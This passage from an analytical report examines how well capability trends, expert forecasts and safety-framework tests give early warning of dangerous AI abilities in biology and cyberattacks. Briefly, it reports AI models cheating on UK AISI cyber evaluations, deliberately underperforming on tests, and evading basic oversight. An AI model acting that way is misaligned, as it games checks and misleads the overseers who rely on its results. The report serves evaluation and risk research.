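Smooth progress in the left column produces a jump in the right one. The jump may still matter a great deal, because someone attacking a network may also need ten steps in a row to work. Schaeffer and colleagues offer risk managers an earlier indicator, which is the success rate on the separate steps. A developer that tracks it can see the rise coming, whereas one that counts only completed attacks will see almost nothing until their success rate is already climbing fast. This works only if testers know the steps in advance. It is also easier to find a smooth curve after an ability has appeared than to predict where the ability will appear.

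### METR's time horizon

Forecasters have followed METR's time horizon more closely than any other trend since 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

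Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records their times, then runs each model about eight times on every task. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon and β is how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted to the forum LessWrong, reports METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

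METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published in March of that year, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the tasks, raising their number from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times under both sets:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
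|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The recent figures fell, and most of the decline from the top to the bottom of the table comes from the choice of period, not the choice of tasks. The choice of period greatly affects the size of a safety buffer. In the earlier example, with tests every six months, safeguards that need two more months and a dangerous level of 40 hours, the alert threshold is about 17 hours if ability doubles every 196 days, 11 hours at 131 days and 6 hours at 89 days.

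Later models improved faster than the long-run rate predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. At the long-run rate, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of about three and a half hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that range was above the forecast. The two faster rates would have given roughly 7 and 17 hours, both within the range.

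The faster pace has also lasted longer than some people expected. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slowdown that year or the next because developers would run out of room to expand reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. But METR's November 2026 update still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

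### Why capability is getting harder to measure

The full title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One reason is that too few tasks are hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the data set a lower limit on its time horizon but hardly any upper limit. The April 2026 essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that the error ranges would be too wide to show whether Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos, was better than Opus 4.6.

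Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. So METR's data are better evidence of how fast models improve than of how long a task any one model can do, which is what an alarm set at exactly 11 hours would rely on.

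Another difficulty is that many important tasks have no answer a computer can check. METR's update added some that require judgment. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to grade, and the staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

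Work inside companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 40-hour horizon on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a 40-hour job. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, since the companies' tasks differ from them in many ways. METR's *Notes* describe a smaller example from March 2026, when project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written software changes that passed automatic tests.

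How much this gap matters for an alarm depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and reinforcement learning suits such tasks. Running a long research program is harder to check, and an alarm based on the horizon may go off too early there.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A trend based on one set of tasks ends when models master them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks, 37 of them by the count in Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay of spring 2026. It relies on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula for a closely related index of mathematics benchmarks:

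P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance is 73 percent for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent for a model two units above. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the statistical fit can place all of them on one scale, though its units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 on Epoch AI's scale and GPT-5 is at 150, but the method doesn't ensure that the next 20 points would add the same amount of danger as those 20.

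In April 2026 Epoch AI used a backtest to study whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict what came later, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. On three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon, a single straight line did worse than two separate lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, rose two to three times as fast as the line for older models.

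The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't determine the growth rate precisely. The analysts who drew a separate line for reasoning models already knew that such models had arrived, so although the backtest shows that the speed-up was real, it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it from the earlier data.

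An industry-wide trend can also hide what is happening at one company. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the index's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. The slope of Anthropic's trend line doubled only in late 2025. A regulator that applied the average rate to every developer would have set one company's buffer too narrow and another's too wide.

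### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and not pass each one until they could monitor their models well enough.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the 13 models for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the right token grew by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. Scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead, since each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute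 than the one before.

The implications for 2027 depend on what caused the fast decline. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of stored-up research at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the fast decline should end. If AI systems are now producing the improvements, it could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code was small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series. Thirteen models from one developer are too few to show which explanation is right.

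The Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar METR index show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a hypothesis METR researchers offered in December, that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Loss measures single predictions, while most benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers.

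Tests that forbid written reasoning give it some support. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for that model. At one doubling a year, that increase should have taken two to four years. The ability also matters for safety, because people can't read a model's reasoning if the model doesn't need to write it down.

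One advantage of loss as a leading indicator is that a developer knows it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and release. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

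But he also points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and an alarm based on loss would have missed large gains in capability. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Over most of the same period, METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a closer comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic has warned that a limit on loss alone would also give developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning.

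Even a perfect forecast of loss does not predict which capabilities a model will have at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Predicting particular scores and rare behavior

Some forecasters therefore try to predict the ability itself. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues projected future values of a general measure of capability, then used its past relation to agent benchmark scores to predict those scores. They expected the best agents to solve 87 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, by the start of 2026. The best published scores at that time were about 81 percent.

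Todd made a similar prediction for Claude Mythos before METR tested it. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index had tracked METR's horizons well, and they implied an 80 percent horizon of around 6 hours. The measured horizon was apparently between 3 and 4 hours, according to gentic.news. Both predictions were somewhat high, but close enough to help a developer decide which tests to prepare.

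A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts, miss a rare harmful behavior, and then release the model to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance was tiny. They measured how the highest chances rose as they added prompts, then extended the pattern to much larger numbers of prompts. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the answer and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-50,000 chance, the method projects the chance for the worst prompt in a million. When the researchers checked such forecasts against samples up to a thousand times larger, most were within a factor of ten of the true value.

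An error of that size is tolerable if the forecast can still distinguish one expected failure a year from a thousand. The forecast also comes before release, when the developer can still act on it. But it assumes that users will send the same sort of prompts as the testers did, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards will not.

### What experts expected

Trends in test scores don't show how many people would die if a model reached a certain level, so researchers have asked experts to estimate this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the conditional-trees study, surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 experienced forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent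 if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Most of the specialists expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then compared models with virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that planned to have DNA screening in place by 2030 would have been at least five years late by the experts' own estimates.

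Only the timing forecast can be checked against what happened. The jump in yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is a considered opinion about one link in the risk model, and there won't be an outcome to check it against soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86 percent if the yearly risk is 1.5 percent and 97 percent if it is 0.3 percent, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

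Experts had underestimated the speed of AI progress before. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the short-term forecasts from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. Specialists had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters had expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had on average given the actual outcomes a 25 percent chance, and superforecasters 10 percent.

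More recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. In early May 2026, according to gentic.news, top superforecasters predicted that the longest 80 percent horizon would be 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos reached that range by the end of May.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert Panel on AI, which began in 2025, should eventually give a fuller record, since it puts new questions to the same group of more than 300 experts at regular intervals. Many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, but one has already been answered. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This suggests that the experts expected much slower progress, though it doesn't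 make their forecast wrong.

Some informed forecasters have instead expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought an 8-hour horizon was plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, implied an 85 percent score on SWE-bench by the end of that August, but a commenter in tdo's thread noted that the best model had scored about 75 percent.

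Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for such errors. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure, about a working week, was above her first estimate and well below her second, but METR had changed its tasks by then and the year was not over.

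### Comparing trends with experts

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling, extended to February 2026 | Horizon of 3.5 hours | About 12 hours | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 | About 81% | Too high |
| Todd, spring 2026 | 80% horizon of 6 hours for Claude Mythos | 3 to 4 hours | Too high |
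| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | 5 years late |
| Biosecurity specialists, 2025 | AI matches top virologists after 2030 | April 2025 | At least 5 years late |
| Superforecasters, May 2026 | 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours by December | Late May | About 7 months late |

This sample is small and uneven, and writers are more likely to revisit a forecast that went badly wrong. The trend forecasts missed in both directions, and their largest error came when the slope changed and the forecaster averaged over the old, slower years. The groups of experts consistently expected AI to take longer than it did, often by years. But people who follow the field closely and expected a sharp acceleration were sometimes too early, so moving every expert's date earlier is not a safe correction.

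Their lead times also differ. Compute gives warning before training starts, and loss gives warning before a model is finished. A time horizon describes a finished model, so it warns of the next model only if someone extends the trend. No one has shown that this works reasonably well more than about six months ahead. Six months is enough time to add monitoring but not to build a DNA screening system. Experts can forecast decades ahead, but a five-year error removes most of the warning when the response takes five years.

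A developer can use trends and expert forecasts where each has the better record. It should estimate the doubling time for its safety buffer from the past year or two of data, check how the buffer would change if growth were twice as fast, and redo both calculations with every major model. Expert surveys are more useful for judging how much harm would follow if a model reached a given level, which can't be estimated from trends. Since experts have been poor at predicting when models will reach a given level, the safeguards they recommend should depend on a test result, not a date.

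## Tests of models used as alarms

Most frontier safety frameworks tie safeguards to test results through if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, certain safeguards will be in place before the next step, usually release. Developers can't measure the capability directly, because that would mean letting a model help with a real attack. They base the alarm on a proxy instead, such as a score on questions about laboratory work with viruses.

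Such an alarm is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR surveyed cover how often the company will test, but only seven cover elicitation, which Magic's and Naver's policies leave out. Eight of the twelve describe conditions for halting development, which matter most when an alarm goes off before the safeguards are ready.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

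Google DeepMind (2024) announced "early warning evaluations" along with the first version of its safety framework. It planned to run them often enough to be warned before a model reached one of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

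Before the first external release of a new frontier model, testers run evaluations built around specific attack scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that users are likely to add later. If the results cross an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached that level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before external release.

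Later versions of the same model get a simpler check, based on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. The company repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine its earlier judgment. It compares each version with the last one that was fully assessed, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without prompting a new assessment.

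The framework leaves much to the company's discretion. It publishes no numbers for its alert thresholds, which may rest on expert opinion as well as scores. If a model crosses a threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include moving the threshold. An alarm that sounds too early needs this kind of correction, but moving the threshold also saves the company the cost of the safeguards, and outsiders who know neither the old value nor the new one can't tell whether the change was justified. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

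Another provision lets Google DeepMind put off choosing a model's safeguards until the model reaches the critical level, because it can't always anticipate which ones the model will need. A company that waits until then to start designing safeguards loses the lead time its safety buffer was meant to provide.

The April 2026 version also added tracked capability levels, which mark significant but not severe risks. One covers weapons of mass destruction. Another covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. Reaching one of these levels leads to a risk assessment and, if necessary, safeguards, whereas reaching an alert threshold may lead only to further analysis.

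### Other developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for the risk of severe harm, High and Critical. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model could amplify existing paths to such harm, while a Critical one could introduce new paths. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development. A High rating is therefore also a warning that Critical may come next. But the two levels are defined in words rather than on a numerical scale, so nobody can calculate the distance between them.

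Both companies take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind may treat a release as less risky if other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The same test result can therefore lead to different safeguards, depending on whether a competitor has already released a similar model.

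Anthropic's 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company had to move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 if it could not rule out that a model had reached the relevant threshold, so an inconclusive test had the same effect as a positive one.

Shanghai AI Laboratory uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and gets routine monitoring. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. When the laboratory tested recent models in July 2025, none crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. A warning that most models trigger still provides some information about the whole field, but it can't help a regulator decide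 which of those models to examine first.

### Three designs for the test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. They differ in cost and in how directly they measure the danger.

| Design | What testers ask | Time and cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Is the new model stronger than one already judged safe? | Days, mostly automated | Indirect, best for clearing weaker models |
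| Bottleneck | Can it do something that now stops most attackers? | A few days to a couple of weeks | Stronger, if experts chose the right obstacle |
| Threat simulation | Does it succeed, or help people succeed, in a realistic attack? | Too expensive to repeat for every model | Most direct, but still a simulation |

A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. If the earlier model was safe to release without special safeguards, a new one that consistently scores lower should be safe too. A somewhat higher score may also be acceptable if both models are far from any threshold. This reasoning fails close to a threshold, because a gain of a few points may correspond to a large gain in dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers rarely check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

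In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify the obstacle that defeats most would-be attackers. For biological weapons, this might be the hands-on skill needed to fix a failed experiment. Testers then compare the model with specialists on that skill, often using a version that refuses less, because a determined attacker may get around refusals. If novices using the model stay well below expert level, testers can take this as evidence that the obstacle remains. They will be wrong if the experts picked the wrong obstacle, and may be wrong if an attacker can combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, when neither would pass the test alone.

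A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack. Novices might try a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without a model (the next section covers such trials), or a model might attack a practice network by itself. The results can overstate the risk, because a trial gives its participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real criminals would have to find for themselves. They can also understate it, because a small trial can miss a real effect. Because of the cost, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running these studies occasionally to gauge the overall risk, then applying the findings to similar models.

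Developers can use the cheaper designs to decide which models need the expensive ones. A harmless model that fails the benchmark comparison leads to a few weeks of extra testing, but a dangerous model that passes may get no further tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may therefore choose to err on the side of sending too many models on for closer examination.

### Leading indicators during training

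All three designs normally test a model that is finished or nearly finished. That may be early enough to guard against misuse by unskilled criminals, who need access to the model, but it may be too late if spies would want to steal the model or if it could take harmful actions on its own inside the company.

For these risks, developers can run lightweight relative assessments during training, which the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators. Staff might track benchmark scores or perplexity (another way of expressing pretraining loss) on scientific text and compare the curve with those of earlier generations. Some developers have begun building dashboards that flag sudden jumps, but this is not yet established practice.

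A jump in scores in a dangerous area should lead to fuller testing. If that confirms the danger, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the training run and restrict which employees may use the model. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

These signs are early but vague. Some benchmarks reveal little until a model is further trained to follow instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean for real-world ability. One promising remedy it describes is to give partial credit on hard tasks or score the component skills separately. As with the ten-step tasks in the previous section, progress on parts of a task can show up well before a model can complete it.

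### Biology alarms since 2025

Anthropic was one of the first companies to strengthen its safeguards in response to an alarm. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It called this decision a precaution and said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

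OpenAI warned publicly in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent product as High about a month later, in July. A month would have been too short to design safeguards from scratch, but OpenAI was already strengthening them when it gave the warning.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) could compare the model's scores with four triggers for the High level. Three are set at the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The fourth, for the test of tacit knowledge (the kind people learn by doing), is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted as their answer.

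| Test of laboratory skill | Trigger | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI uses the right-hand column as a conservative upper limit. On that basis, GPT-6 Astra exceeds three of the four triggers, and OpenAI treats it as High. The company says trials of real laboratory work may eventually change this conclusion.

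More than a year after the first High rating, OpenAI had still not rated a model Critical in biology. A model qualifies as Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI now tests for this with four design tasks. In one, the model studies 5,000 variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy, then predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. The provisional trigger is a rank correlation of 0.6 between predictions and measurements; a simple method scores 0.288. GPT-6 Astra did not cross the Critical threshold on any of the four tasks. Three of the tasks are new, and OpenAI expects to change the triggers as it learns more, so there is little evidence yet of how much warning they would give.

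### Cyber alarms since 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold in spring 2025. The company thought a new version might reach the critical level within a few months. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, also crossed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. The company therefore had at least half a year to prepare after the first alert, longer than it had expected.

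OpenAI had less time. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results only a few days old. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

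OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including in training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The move from High to Critical had taken about seven months, and the release came four weeks after the first Critical alarm.

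Several results, rather than a single score, led to the Critical rating. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and linked them into complete attacks.

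An outside test gave a more mixed picture. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the security risks of AI models, success on its attacks against real software and hardware rose as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row mean the test can still measure progress. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels do not reliably measure what is difficult for an AI. A model could reach a trigger set at half the Hard challenges before one set at half the Medium challenges.

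The August alarm came early enough for OpenAI to delay the release, but only after the model had the capability.

These alarms are harder to score than the currency-crisis signals in the second section. When an alarm leads to stronger safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous enough to cause one. Outsiders can still check whether later tests supported the alarm. Later tests supported the Astra alarm within a month, but the High ratings for biology remain precautions.

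### The UK cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a clearer record of how short the warning can be. Its early hacking tests adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players break into a system to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. AISI moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through from start to finish.

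In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete an AISI range. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to discover, but Zero Energy had none that its designers knew of.

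AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, but even 78 percent would be high for an attacker who can try again for $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

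The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so someone watching only this number would have had no warning before the range was beaten. The result was also late for some decisions. GPT-6 Astra had been public since September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, only about a week before that model's launch.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons not to equate the range with a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, who might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. It was small and had no cloud services. A configuration error also let the models bypass outer systems they were meant to break into before reaching the protected ones. But AISI noted that better software around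 the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

High scores also need checking because a model that cheats can set off an alarm without having the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's trend estimates also lagged behind models' progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models had surpassed the earlier projections. A defender who planned around the November figure would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at the February rate.

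Companies that defend networks have a second, slightly later deadline. A developer can put safeguards on a model it runs itself, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. Still, a company that needs a year to replace old systems should not wait for an open-weight model to beat the range before it starts.

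### Why a silent alarm may mislead

A low score may reflect how testers ran the test. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test in biology differ by the equivalent of 16 questions. The model was well below the 80 percent trigger if it knew none of those answers, and above it if it knew them all, so whether it reached the trigger depends on what OpenAI assumes about refusals. Testing a version without refusal training, as OpenAI does for its Critical biology tests, would give a better measure of what the model knows.

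Token limits also affect test results. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months came from tests that allowed each model 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The tasks were different, but a similar limit on the range would have stopped a typical successful attack after 3 or 4 percent of its tokens. AISI found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. A test with a low limit can therefore mislead evaluators about the present danger and the time left.

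A test also stops giving new warnings once it is saturated, meaning that recent models have largely mastered it. OpenAI thinks two of its four High biology tests may have reached this point and is considering retiring them.

Models keep improving while a saturated test is being replaced. Suppose AISI needs five months to build a new range and wants it to last a year. If the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about twelvefold over those 17 months. The range would therefore have to take an expert about 12 times as long as the longest task models can complete when construction starts. Every model would fail a range that hard at first, which is another reason to score the steps separately.

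Some models can also recognize a test or deliberately score below their ability. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra if the model did so covertly.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date as users find better prompts and tools, sometimes within months of a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests either leaving a margin for these improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. A developer could print an expiry date next to each score and test again after that date, even if the model has not changed.

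## Trials with people: whether test scores predict real help

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but the danger from misuse depends on what people can do with it. A model may answer virology questions better than virologists and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, or who could have found the answer with a search engine. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can run a trial that randomly assigns people to do the same task with or without it. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift.

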